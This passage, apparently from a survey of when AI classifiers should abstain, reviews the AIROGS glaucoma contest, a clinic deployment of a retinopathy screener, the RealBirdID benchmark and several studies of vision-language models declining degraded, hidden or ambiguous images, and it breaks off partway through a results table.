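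The contest's *Data and challenge* page gives a total of 113,893 photographs, 1,161 more than the paper. The difference is probably the ungradable photographs that the organisers removed from the training set. If so, ungradable photographs made up (1,554 + 1,161)/113,893, or 2.4 per cent, of the original collection.

### Two scores for glaucoma and two for gradability

For each photograph, a program gave a score for how likely glaucoma was and another for how likely the photograph was to be ungradable. It also gave a yes-or-no decision on each. The organisers used four measures:

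- Partial area under the curve summarises sensitivity to glaucoma across all cutoffs with a specificity of 90 to 100 per cent. With the usual rescaling, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1.
- Sensitivity at 95 per cent specificity is the share of glaucoma cases that a program finds when it wrongly flags one healthy eye in 20.
- Cohen's kappa measures how well a program's decisions on gradability match the final labels, after allowing for chance.
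- Area under the curve for gradability is the probability that a random ungradable photograph gets a higher ungradability score than a random gradable one.

The organisers ranked the teams on each of four measures and averaged the ranks. They focused on high specificity for glaucoma because the disease is fairly rare, and even a small rate of false alarms would send many healthy people to a specialist.

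The two glaucoma measures cover only the gradable photographs, but they cover all 9,736 of them, including any the program would have declined. A program that declines too many photographs loses points for gradability but not for glaucoma detection. The glaucoma measures therefore don't show how many cases a program would find if it examined only the photographs it considered gradable.

| Measure | Best team | Best score | Human graders | Best combination of teams |
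|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma: partial area | PUMCH-eye | 0.90 | not given | 0.91 |
| Glaucoma: sensitivity at 95% specificity | PUMCH-eye | 0.85 | 0.86 at 94% | 0.87 |
| Gradability: kappa | probably Eyelab | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradability: area under the curve | RWTH-CuP | 0.99 | not given | 0.99 |

The paper credits the best kappa to "Temirgali", the first name of one of its authors, Temirgali Aimyshev, instead of to a team. His place in the author list suggests that he was on the Eyelab team. The last column averages the outputs of between two and six teams. The organisers chose the number of teams that gave the best result on the test set, so those figures may be slightly optimistic.

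The comparison with human graders favours the humans, because their answers helped to set the final labels. When two graders agreed, both were automatically counted as correct. A program had no such advantage, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.85 is weak evidence that people are better at judging gradability.

Even a program with an area of 0.99 would decline many usable photographs if ungradable ones were rare. At 97 per cent specificity, RWTH-CuP's program caught 90 per cent of the ungradable photographs, while human graders caught 95 per cent. If 2 per cent of 10,000 photographs were ungradable, the program would decline 180 of the 200 ungradable photographs, but also 294 of the 9,800 gradable ones. About six in ten of the photographs it declined would therefore be usable. Its kappa would fall from about 0.84 on the contest's test set to about 0.52 on these 10,000 photographs, only because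 ungradable ones are rarer.

### Looking for the optic disc

The three top-ranked teams all judged gradability with a network that locates the optic disc. Eyelab's method was the simplest, treating a photograph as ungradable if the network couldn't find a disc. PUMCH-eye marked the disc in 40 photographs and the blood vessels in 40, and trained networks to find both. Another network estimated image quality from the vessel map, and the program added 0.75 to the ungradability score if it found no disc.

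RWTH-CuP marked 3,221 discs. A network can find a disc that is too blurred to grade, so the team also looked through the 4,000 training photographs in which its network was least confident and picked out 600 that seemed almost ungradable. It trained a second network to separate these from 2,000 good ones. The final score was (1 − *c*) + *g*, where *c* was the confidence that a disc had been found and *g* was the second network's estimate that the photograph was ungradable. A doctor then chose the cutoff by looking at scored photographs.

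The AIROGS rules let teams label the training images themselves, which weakens the benchmark as a test of programs that have never been trained on bad photographs. RWTH-CuP and PUMCH-eye could find the worst training images and use them as substitutes for the ungradable photographs that the organisers had withheld. Team UPF+AIML, which finished fifth, made its own substitutes by changing the brightness, colour and blur of good photographs until they were useless for diagnosis.

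Most lower-ranked teams used general methods that would work for any kind of image. *Computer Aided Diagnosis and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Glaucoma Screening* (2022) describes the eighth-placed team's method, which capped unusually strong signals inside the network and then calculated a score from the glaucoma classifier's outputs. De Vente and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the eye helps more than general methods. One likely reason is that a classifier can give uncertain outputs for a sharp photograph of a borderline case, even though a grader would call the photograph gradable. Checking for a visible disc avoids this confusion. But the contest can't isolate the cause, because it had only 14 teams and they also differed in their networks and training images.

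Team YC did well with a general method, MC-Dropout, after improving the cutoff. This was the method that never abstained in VisAlign's main experiment. The team made 20 randomised predictions for each photograph and tested statistically whether their average differed from 0.5. It came only eleventh at ranking photographs by gradability but fourth on kappa, which depends on the cutoff.

The organisers also ran the programs on DRIMDB, another set of eye photographs, with 125 good images, 69 poor ones and 22 that didn't show a retina. The best program reached a kappa of 0.94. This score combines two reasons for abstaining, because the poor photographs are unclear and the other 22 images are out-of-class. The organisers had to check that the optic disc was visible in every "good" image, since DRIMDB's designers may not have rated the images with glaucoma in mind.

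The follow-up contest, JustRAIGS, lists only the two glaucoma labels. Its test set has 9,741 photographs, almost exactly the number of gradable photographs in the AIROGS test set, so the organisers seem to have dropped the ones that models had to decline.

### When a clinic's program declines a fifth of its photographs

AIROGS was partly a response to problems with a Google program for detecting diabetic retinopathy in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the program. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and nurses could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to assess a photograph. The program could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

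Google's program declined more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set standard, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that the program might decline a photograph with blur or dark areas because these could hide something needed for a diagnosis.

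A patient whose photograph the program declined had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes tried to retake or edit the photograph. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, which made retaking photographs slow.

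Nurses were especially frustrated when the program declined a photograph in which they could see no disease. "Some images are blurry, and I can still read it," said one person who worked with it, quoted by Grand Challenge. The program may still have been right to decline. A nurse may overlook early disease, and a program trained on sharp scans may misread a blurred photograph that an experienced person can interpret. If the program would misread the photograph, declining is right under Averly and Chao's model-specific rule, even if the photograph is gradable by professional standards.

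When the program declined a photograph, the researchers now had an eye specialist review it with the patient's medical records to check whether the patient needed to travel, rather than referring the patient automatically. This made each abstention less of a burden on the patient without requiring a change to the program's cutoff.

### Excluded, referred or missed

Screening studies differ in how they count ungradable photographs. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy in real clinical settings* (2022) excluded them, which reduced its sample from 7,454 photographs of 3,270 patients to 7,195 photographs of 3,189 patients. A larger Thai trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, included ungradable photographs among its reasons for referral. It referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5 per cent), but this figure also includes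 referrals for eye disease and poor eyesight.

*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* graded each eye from several photographs. A single photograph with signs of disease made the eye referable. Otherwise, two or more ungradable photographs made the eye ungradable, but one among clear photographs did not.

The counting rule can change the results a great deal. Suppose 1,000 patients are screened and 100 have the disease. The program declines the photographs of 200 patients, 30 of whom have the disease. Among the other 800, it flags 63 of the 70 with the disease and 73 of the 730 without it.

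| How the study counts the 200 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes them | 63/70 = 90% | 657/730 = 90% | 136 of 800 |
| Counts them as referrals | 93/100 = 93% | 657/900 = 73% | 336 of 1,000 |
| Counts them as not referred, so the 30 with the disease are misses | 63/100 = 63% | 827/900 = 92% | 136 of 1,000 |

The program's outputs are the same in every row. If a program declines a share *u* of the patients with the disease and has a sensitivity of *s* among the rest, its overall sensitivity is *u* + (1 − *u*)*s* when declined patients count as referrals and (1 − *u*)*s* when they count as misses. The difference is *u*, which is 30 percentage points here.

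Excluding the 200 shows how well the program reads the photographs it accepts but not how many it accepts, so the result, like selective risk, needs to be reported with coverage. Counting abstentions as referrals lets a program increase its sensitivity by declining more patients. A program that declined everybody would have a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 0. The specificity column shows this problem as long as the study counts abstentions as referrals there too.

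The best rule depends on what happens to the patients whose photographs the program declines. If all 200 see a specialist who makes the right diagnosis, the screening finds 93 of the 100 cases. If only half of the 30 with the disease see the specialist, it finds 63 + 15 = 78. A hospital could measure this by following up these patients.

In the example, the disease is more common among declined patients (15 per cent) than among the others (about 9 per cent). Such a difference is plausible. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found ungradable photographs in 6 per cent of participants in a large British health study, and these participants appeared to be at higher risk of health problems. Small pupils and cloudiness inside the eye may partly explain why their photographs were poor. If sicker people are harder to photograph, excluding them leaves a group that is healthier, on average, than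 everyone who came for screening.

The AIROGS organisers calculated the best sensitivity, 0.85, only on gradable photographs, so it is a figure of the first kind. The contest's labels are not enough to recalculate it by the other two rules, because eyes labelled "ungradable" have no diagnosis. Recalculating it would require examining those patients separately, for example with a visual field test.

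## RealBirdID: birds that cannot be identified from the photograph

The AIROGS graders declined a photograph when they couldn't see enough of the eye, but a bird may be impossible to identify even when it is in clear view. The willow flycatcher and the alder flycatcher, two small North American birds, look almost identical. Birdwatchers tell them apart mainly by song, and a sharp photograph of the whole bird usually isn't enough.

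*RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes photographs from which the bird's species cannot be identified. It covers 248 genera and 3,442 species, with 31,885 "answerable" photographs that a system should identify to species. Another 3,253 "unanswerable" photographs show birds from the same genera, and for these the system should abstain and give a reason. The question always amounts to "what species is this bird?", so any reason to abstain must come from the picture and not, as in VizWiz, from the user's question.

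### How a photograph became unanswerable

The photographs come from iNaturalist, where users upload sightings and other users suggest identifications. iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment and how do observations qualify* explains that a sighting becomes "Research Grade" when more than two-thirds of the identifiers agree on a species. It can also qualify with a broader identification, such as a genus, if users vote that this is as good as it can be. Lawrence and colleagues didn't require Research Grade for the unanswerable group, because they were looking for real disagreement about the species. They selected the photographs in four steps:

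1. From 1.4 million bird sightings, they took the first photograph of each and used two programs to remove pictures without a visible bird or with poor image quality. About 410,000 remained.
2. They kept sightings with at least two contributors and at least one identification to genus, and dropped dead birds, eggs and feathers.
3. They searched the users' comments for wording that explained the doubt, and kept sightings that the community had identified no further than genus. This left 5,300.
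4. An expert checked some of these against *Birds of the World*, a reference work, and threw out cases that were too hard to decide or had mistakes in the discussion. The researchers used the results to improve the text search, which left about 3,400.

An expert checked only a subset of RealBirdID's labels, so most of them come from an automatic search of what iNaturalist users wrote. VisAlign records disagreement about its Uncertain images in a label distribution, but RealBirdID has no such distribution and treats disagreement as evidence that abstaining is the only right response.

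Each unanswerable photograph has one of three recorded reasons.

| Reason | What the photograph lacks | What might settle the species |
|---|---|---|
| Low image quality | Clarity | A sharper or closer photograph |
| Angle or occlusion | The part of the bird that matters | A photograph from another side |
| Sound needed | Nothing that a better photograph could add | A recording of the bird |

The experiments use only these three reasons, but the text search also looked for others, including the bird's age or sex, worn feathers and possible hybrids. The conference abstract by Lawrence and colleagues gives "out of range" as an example of a reason, although the experiments do not use it.

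A post on the site's Australian branch, iNaturalist (2019), shows that a photograph's clarity poorly predicts whether the bird can be identified to species. The writer's blurry, heavily cropped photograph of a wedge-tailed eagle reached Research Grade because the shape of the tail was enough to identify the bird at that location. A raven photographed in an Australian park was identified only to genus, because such ravens are hard to tell apart even in good photographs.

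The "low quality" photographs also exclude the worst ones people upload, because the first step had already removed those. A picture as bad as the blurred zebra would probably never have reached the benchmark.

### Are the answerable photographs answerable?

For the answerable group, Lawrence and colleagues took up to 200 Research Grade photographs of every species in the chosen genera. They don't describe checking whether each photograph is enough by itself to identify the bird. People on iNaturalist can usually see where and when someone saw the bird, and often several photographs of it, while the models in the main tests received only one picture. The eagle would count as answerable, but its tail identifies the species only for someone who knows the location.

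*Things to be aware of*, a user's notes on iNaturalist, points out that an observation can also reach Research Grade when one person suggests a name and another agrees, and that the site has no reputation system to show whether either is an expert.

The unanswerable labels are more reliable in this respect, because people had more information than the models and still couldn't agree on a species. Lawrence and colleagues report no human score on the answerable group, so we don't know how many of those birds a good birdwatcher could identify from the photographs alone.

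### Scoring two skills at once

A diagram near the start of the paper promises one summary score for telling similar species apart and abstaining on unanswerable photographs. The methods section then defines three separate scores instead. The only formula that combines the two skills in one number appears in a side comparison, which uses the harmonic mean. If *A* is accuracy on answerable photographs and *U* is accuracy on unanswerable ones, the score is

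2*AU*/(*A* + *U*).

The results below are for four imaginary systems, where *U* is the share of unanswerable photographs on which a system abstains. Three of the systems have an accuracy of 17 per cent because that was the best accuracy on the main test.

| System | *A* | *U* | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 17% | 0% | 8.5 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 50 | 0 |
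| Abstains on half of the unanswerable photographs | 17% | 50% | 33.5 | 25 |
| Abstains on all of them | 17% | 100% | 58.5 | 29 |

With a plain average, always abstaining would easily beat the third system. The harmonic mean scores both trivial strategies at zero, but it depends mostly on the weaker skill. Abstaining on all of the unanswerable photographs instead of half adds only four points, so while species accuracy is this low, the score is a poor measure of abstention.

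The main results measure the two skills separately. For abstention, the researchers vary the confidence threshold and plot the share of unanswerable photographs declined against the share of answerable ones declined. As with gradability in AIROGS, the area under this curve shows how well a model ranks one group against the other, and a perfect score here is 100. A model that always answers or always abstains scores 50, because it treats all photographs alike.

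For classification, they use a measure from Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, which gives partial credit for a correct but less specific answer. If the list has *N* species and the answer covers *n* of them, a correct answer earns

log₂ *N* − log₂ *n*

and a wrong answer earns nothing. With 3,442 species, the maximum is about 11.7. "Crow or raven" covers 53 species and earns 51 per cent of that, while naming a genus of two similar grebes earns 91 per cent. Always abstaining amounts to answering "bird" every time, which is always correct and earns 0. A system that always names a species earns a share equal to its accuracy, so one that is right 17 per cent of the time gets 17 per cent of the maximum. Lawrence and colleagues again vary the threshold and report the area under the curve of information against accuracy.

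### What the models did

The researchers tested six vision-language models and ten models, such as CLIP, that match a picture to written names. BioCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on pictures of living things. The separation column shows the area for abstention described above.

| Model | Species accuracy, answerable | Genus accuracy, answerable | Genus accuracy, unanswerable | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
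| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% | 49.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% | 60.1% | 46.2 |
| MetaCLIP, largest version | 11.8% | 56.1% | 63.6% | 42.5 |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% | 58.6% | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 6.7% | 40.6% | 52.6% | 41.7 |
| SigLIP | 3.7% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 24.7% | 37.4% | 39.2 |

Random guessing among 3,442 species would be right about 0.03 per cent of the time, so even Gemma's 3.1 per cent reflects some knowledge of birds. The main difficulty is telling closely related species apart. GPT-5 identified the genus of nearly half of the answerable birds, but the species of fewer than a quarter as many.

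These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers set GPT-5 and Gemini to their minimum level of reasoning, so the results don't show what current systems can do. A newer encoder, BioCLIP-2, reached 41 per cent. The supplement to *RealBirdID* (2026) reports that 56.5 per cent of the answerable photographs overlapped with BioCLIP-2's training data, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

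Fifteen of the 16 models were worse than random at separating the two groups, although Lawrence and colleagues describe the models as barely better than random. Those 15 scored below 50, the score a program would get by giving every picture the same confidence. This means that they were typically more confident about the unanswerable photographs than the answerable ones.

The mix of birds may explain this better than a lack of caution. Crows and ravens, large white-headed gulls, and kingbirds make up 29 per cent of the unanswerable photographs in the paper's breakdown by genus. (The percentages imply a total of about 2,300 photographs instead of 3,253, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The answerable group has up to 200 photographs of each species, so it is spread over many rarer birds. All 16 models recognised the genus more often in the unanswerable group, and they may have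 been confident there because the birds were familiar kinds. Comparing photographs within each genus would remove most of that effect.

GPT-5's confidence helped to show which of its answers were wrong, although it didn't show which photographs were unanswerable. Its species accuracy was 10.4 per cent when it answered everything, but averaged 21.5 per cent as the researchers removed progressively more of its least confident answers.

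Better classifiers weren't better at separating the groups either. The paper reports a non-significant correlation of 0.60 between classification and separation across the ten encoders, but the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.2. Among the three sizes of MetaCLIP, the better classifiers were worse at separation.

The researchers also gave the models a list of the species likely to occur where each photograph was taken. The average classification score rose from 57 to 88, but nearly all the lists contained only species from the right genus, so the lists themselves account for much of the gain. Separation improved for the encoders and got worse for the vision-language models, with Gemini falling from 46.2 to 39.3. Some lists contained just one species, which contradicts the gold label if the photograph is marked unanswerable. Either the location is enough to identify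 the species, or the list is too short.

### Abstaining in words, and saying why

The separation scores come from the models' internal probabilities. In another test, Lawrence and colleagues used only unanswerable photographs and counted a vision-language model as abstaining only if its written reply indicated that it couldn't name the species. They worded each instruction in 15 equivalent ways.

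Small changes in wording had large effects on how often some models abstained. InternVL3's abstention rate typically ranged from 3 to 23 per cent depending on the phrasing. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average rate from 15 to 67 per cent, while Gemma 3 hardly ever abstained whatever the instruction. This test didn't include answerable photographs, so Qwen's higher rate doesn't show that it could tell which photographs to decline. With the same instruction, it might have declined answerable ones just as often.

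How often a model declined a photograph depended little on the recorded reason the bird could not be identified. Across four models, abstention rates ranged from 4 to 28 per cent for low image quality, 5 to 29 per cent for angle or occlusion, and 4 to 28 per cent when sound was needed to identify the bird. The largest gap within one model was between 16 per cent for image quality and 10 per cent for sound.

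Whether the explanation was right depended heavily on the problem with the photograph. When Qwen abstained on a low-quality photograph, it always cited the quality. When the recorded problem was angle or occlusion, it gave the right reason 57.6 per cent of the time and cited quality in the other 42.4 per cent. Llama 3.2 and InternVL3 showed the same tendency. Almost no model ever gave the need to hear the bird as its reason. Qwen's perfect result on low-quality photographs is weak evidence that it had detected the blur, because a program that always cited image quality would also be right about all of them.

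A wrong reason for declining can lead the user to the wrong remedy. Someone who photographs a silent flycatcher and is told that the picture is too poor may return with a longer lens, when a sound recorder would have helped.

Some of the reasons scored as wrong may still be partly right. A distant bird can be blurred, half hidden and silent all at once, but the benchmark compares each model's answer with a single recorded reason. An answer that cites blur is wrong if the user wrote that only the song could identify the species, because a sharper photograph wouldn't help, but it could be just as good as the recorded reason if the user mentioned the song as one of several problems.

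### Which level, and whose eyes?

Nearly all the birds in the unanswerable group can be identified by genus, though not by species. The largest MetaCLIP model got the genus right for 63.6 per cent of these photographs. The raven in the Australian park belongs in a must-abstain group if the classes are species, but it moves to a must-classify group if one of the classes is "crow or raven", and it would be trivial to classify in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

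Conversely, some of VisAlign's Must-Act photographs of zebras might be impossible to classify if the task were to name which of the three zebra species they showed. Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing broad classes.

Deng and colleagues' method lets a system choose how specific a label to give each picture. It aims for the most informative answers that keep overall accuracy above a set minimum, so a system that is unsure whether a picture shows a kangaroo can answer "mammal" instead of declining. Similarly, a birdwatcher who can't tell which species of crow is in a photograph still learns something from the label "crow". On this view, answering and abstaining are two ends of a scale.

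Changes in taxonomy can also change how finely a bird must be identified. In 2020, the American Ornithological Society merged the northwestern crow into the American crow, which removed the need to tell them apart. When taxonomists split a species into two that look alike, photographs that had a clear answer no longer have one.

Which photographs fall into this group also depends on who has looked at them. AIROGS tested its graders before they labelled anything, but an iNaturalist sighting relies on whichever users happen to come across it. A gull specialist might name a young gull that three enthusiasts had left at genus. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on expert judgment and that experts may disagree about what counts as an obstructed view. Sightings on iNaturalist stay open to new identifications, so a researcher could check how many of the 3,253 have since reached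 species level. This would roughly measure how many were unanswerable only to the people who had already seen them.

In *Genus Level ID as Research Grade*, a thread on the site's forum, a user explains that people often vote "as good as it can be" for genera that nobody, however experienced, can identify to species from photographs alone, such as those that require dissection.

"Sound needed" is a similar claim about birds, but RealBirdID can't test it because its photographs with that label, like VizWiz's unrecognisable pictures, have no recorded correct answer to check a model against. iNaturalist accepts sound recordings as well as photographs, so a designer could collect sightings in which the species was identified from a recording, show the models only the photograph and check their answers against that identification.

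## Vision-language models shown degraded, hidden and ambiguous evidence

RealBirdID counted written abstentions only on photographs that models should decline, so a model that always declined would have scored perfectly on this measure. Four other studies gave vision-language models both questions to answer and questions to decline, using deliberately damaged pictures, hidden objects or scenes with more than one plausible reading. Three also varied the prompt, which helps show whether the models responded to the evidence or to the instructions.

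### Letting a model answer "unknown"

In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The models had to sort ImageNet photographs into CIFAR-10's ten classes, which include cat, ship and truck.

In one test, researchers damaged 1,000 photographs with noise, blur, pixelation or overlaid patterns, at several strengths. The ordinary prompt asked the model to choose one of ten classes. A second prompt also told it to answer "unknown" if it found a picture very ambiguous and couldn't classify it confidently. With the ordinary prompt, accuracy fell as the damage increased. With the second prompt, the models declined more pictures as the damage increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher, nearly perfect in several settings. Some larger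 models declined even with the ordinary prompt. For example, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 72B replied that none of the classes applied to a very noisy picture of a cat.

Wang and Nalisnick keep the original label as the correct answer at every level of damage and set no point at which a picture becomes unrecognisable. They measure accuracy only on the pictures that a model answers, so accuracy here is 1 minus the selective risk. A model could therefore score high accuracy by declining too many pictures. The models abstained more often as the damage increased, which is better evidence that they were responding to the pictures.

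A separate test did include pictures that must be declined. It mixed 1,800 photographs of the listed classes with 1,200 of other things. The researchers also varied how the models reached their answers. The table gives the share of out-of-class photographs each model declined.

| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first | Describes the picture first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | 21.5% | 75.7% | 91.7% |
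| Llama 3.2 11B | 49.2% | 71.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 54.9% | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 96.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% |

At least 96 per cent of each model's abstentions were correct in every column. Describing the picture first therefore seems to have helped Qwen 2 7B and Llama 3.2 11B notice what was in it, since general caution would have made them decline more pictures from the listed classes too. A few labels may be wrong, because Wang and Nalisnick found no ImageNet match for "horse", although ImageNet has a class for sorrel horses. Some photographs labelled out-of-class may therefore show a horse.

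The same approach worked less well on electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. The models saw 1,000 real traces, half of them normal, and 500 drawings of random lines. GPT-4o mini declined all the drawings but, judging by its published scores, also declined about 890 of the real traces. The prompt allowed "unknown" for any trace the model couldn't classify, so many of these abstentions followed the instructions even though the benchmark counted them as errors. Qwen 2 7B separated traces from drawings almost perfectly, but that doesn't show whether it could tell a normal trace from an abnormal one.

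### Why galaxies remained hard

Wang and Nalisnick also used 5,000 images from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The models chose among four shapes or answered "unknown". The researchers grouped the images by the share of volunteers who chose the most popular shape: over 75 per cent, 50 to 75 per cent, or under 50 per cent. The models were less accurate on images where fewer volunteers agreed, and letting them answer "unknown" barely improved their accuracy.

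To find out why, Wang and Nalisnick had the models write several captions for each picture, with some randomness, and measured how much the captions differed in meaning. For everyday photographs, the captions varied more as the damage increased, and more for pictures that the models declined. For galaxies, the variation stayed the same however much the volunteers disagreed. Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models know too little about galaxies for ambiguous features, such as faint spiral arms, to affect how much the captions vary.

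The labels may explain part of the fall in accuracy. In the most disputed group, fewer than half of the volunteers chose the "correct" shape, so a model could be marked wrong for an answer that many volunteers also gave. Volunteers could also choose shapes that weren't among the models' four options. Comparing the models' answers with the full label distribution, as CIFAR-10H does, would have separated these cases from plain mistakes.

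### Removing, damaging and contradicting the evidence

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) edited questions with known answers to make them unanswerable. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 questions, of which 942 are unanswerable. It draws 553 questions from MMMU, a set of exam questions with figures, and 1,526 from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long documents.

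The edits to the exam questions vary by modality dependency, meaning how far the answer depends on the figure or on the text. Covering a decorative figure leaves the question answerable, so the designers edited the wording of those questions instead. The edits to the documents vary by evidence sufficiency, meaning whether the pages still contain what the answer requires. There are 22 kinds of edit, such as covering at least 70 per cent of a figure with black rectangles, or hiding half of the relevant pages and cropping the others.

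Two vision-language models checked each edited question. The designers kept the question if both models labelled it unanswerable, and sent it to people if the models disagreed. Three annotators later checked a sample of the accepted labels and confirmed 98 per cent of them. This human check matters because the checking models came from the same family as models in the test.

Madhusudhan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5-VL 32B. They broke down the results by type of edit for Claude, using a prompt that strongly urged it to abstain if unsure:

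| Source | Edit | Questions | Claude abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | Crop or cover the figure | 80 | 26% |
| Exams | Blur, darken or partly block the figure | 60 | 43% |
| Exams | Give the question a contradiction or a second valid reading | 48 | 46% |
| Exams | Ask for something the figure can't show | 65 | 79% |
| Documents | Add a note that contradicts the document | 85 | 38% |
| Documents | Ask about a period the document doesn't cover | 54 | 65% |
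| Documents | Alter or erase numbers, or merge table columns | 196 | 71% |
| Documents | Hide, mask or blur the relevant part | 354 | 86% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to answer when it is degraded or contradictory. This fits the benchmark's document questions better than its exam questions, where models abstained least when the figure was cropped or covered, even less than when it was blurred. But in another test on the documents, which counted low confidence as abstaining, Claude abstained most often when the figure was blurred, on 96 per cent of questions. The researchers also suggest a broader explanation, that models abstain when the gap in the evidence is obvious. This fits both sets of questions better, but they developed it from these results and would need new questions to test it.

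Some of MM-AQA's gold labels are doubtful too. When its designers added a contradictory note to a document, they left the original evidence intact. A careful reader might trust a table in the document over a stray note at the end and answer correctly, but the benchmark accepts only abstention.

A program might still be able to read the darkened figures, as with VisAlign's darkest pictures. The designers divided every pixel value by 15, so black lines would still differ from a white background by 17 levels if the image file preserves those values.

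### Objects hidden behind furniture

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly how much of a target object was visible by generating rooms in 3D and placing a piece of furniture between the camera and the target. They calculated the share of it that remained visible by comparing the views with and without the furniture. They then asked models whether the target was visible and how its position, distance and size compared with those of other objects.

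If less than 5 per cent of the target is visible, the correct answer to the questions about position, distance and size is "Cannot determine", but the question about visibility still has a definite answer. For targets that were only partly hidden, human reviewers removed any question they couldn't reliably answer from the picture.

Human reviewers therefore decided which partly hidden targets belonged in the must-classify group, but a fixed cutoff defined the must-abstain group. The cutoff will sometimes be wrong, because seeing 4 per cent of a sofa could be enough to tell that it is to the left of a table, especially since the question already names the sofa. The reviewers could have judged the must-abstain questions as well.

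The study measures abstention by precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were correct, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. About 220 in every 1,000 questions were unanswerable. GPT-4o abstained on about 334 in every 1,000, including 140 of the unanswerable ones, so its precision was 42 per cent (140/334) and its recall was 64 per cent (140/220). GPT-5-mini abstained on about 29 in every 1,000, of which 18 or 19 were unanswerable, so its precision was higher, at 63 per cent, but its recall was only 8 per cent.

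The last column of this table follows from the published figures.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 50.4% | 45.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 45.3% | 42.0% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% | 1% |
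| InternVL3 8B | 54.0% | 8.3% | 2% |

No model exceeded 55 per cent on both precision and recall when abstaining, though Gemini 3 Flash came close. A model that always abstained would have a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 22 per cent. All eight models had much higher precision than that, so their abstentions weren't random.

The models did well on the visibility questions, which suggests they could usually tell when the target was hidden. Even so, they often still gave its position or size.

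Zhang and colleagues report the same 55 per cent limit for pictures with a misleading perspective, where the smaller of two paintings, for example, might look larger because the camera is closer to it. Low recall on these pictures isn't necessarily a fault, because the benchmark counts the true size relation as the correct answer and reports abstentions separately.

Another task gives a model credit for declining to answer from a misleading picture only if it then chooses a view that would settle the question. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 picked the most useful of five views 71 per cent of the time. When it first had to decide whether it needed another view, it succeeded on only 29 per cent of the questions, a figure that includes the ones it answered correctly straight away.

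### A panel of models chooses the ambiguous pictures

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) defines a picture as ambiguous if it has at least two plausible readings that call for different responses, one of the readings is unsafe, and nothing visible shows which is right. Unlabelled capsules, for instance, might be vitamins or illegal drugs. This differs from class confusion and recognisability uncertainty because everyone may agree that the picture shows capsules.

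The test pictures came from MM-SafetyBench, an existing set of computer-generated images paired with questions. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each pair clearly safe, clearly unsafe or ambiguous. Reddy and colleagues kept the 931 pairs that all three called ambiguous. GPT-5.4 then scored the responses of the models under test by a rubric with two labels:

- 1 if the model recognised the situation as ambiguous and declined for that reason
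- 0 if it treated the situation as clearly safe or clearly unsafe, whether it helped or refused.

A refusal for the wrong reason therefore scores the same as a confident answer.

HumblePRM is a process reward model, a program that scores each step of another model's reasoning. The model being trained first describes the picture, then judges whether the description is enough to act on, and finally responds. Reddy and colleagues trained the reward model on 3,000 examples. In half of them every step was correct, in a quarter the description was wrong, and in a quarter the description was right but the confidence was unjustified. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on the same examples with labels only for the final response.

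Each reward model was then used to train Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E4B by reinforcement learning. The model wrote four responses to each of 2,500 prompts, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The results include a later re-scoring with a rubric that has three labels: helped, abstained because of ambiguity, or failed to answer for another reason.

| Model | Reward | Clear pictures: accuracy | Ambiguous pictures: correct, two labels | Ambiguous pictures: abstained, three labels | Clear safe pictures: abstained, three labels |
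|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 47.4% | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen | Final response | 54.7% | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
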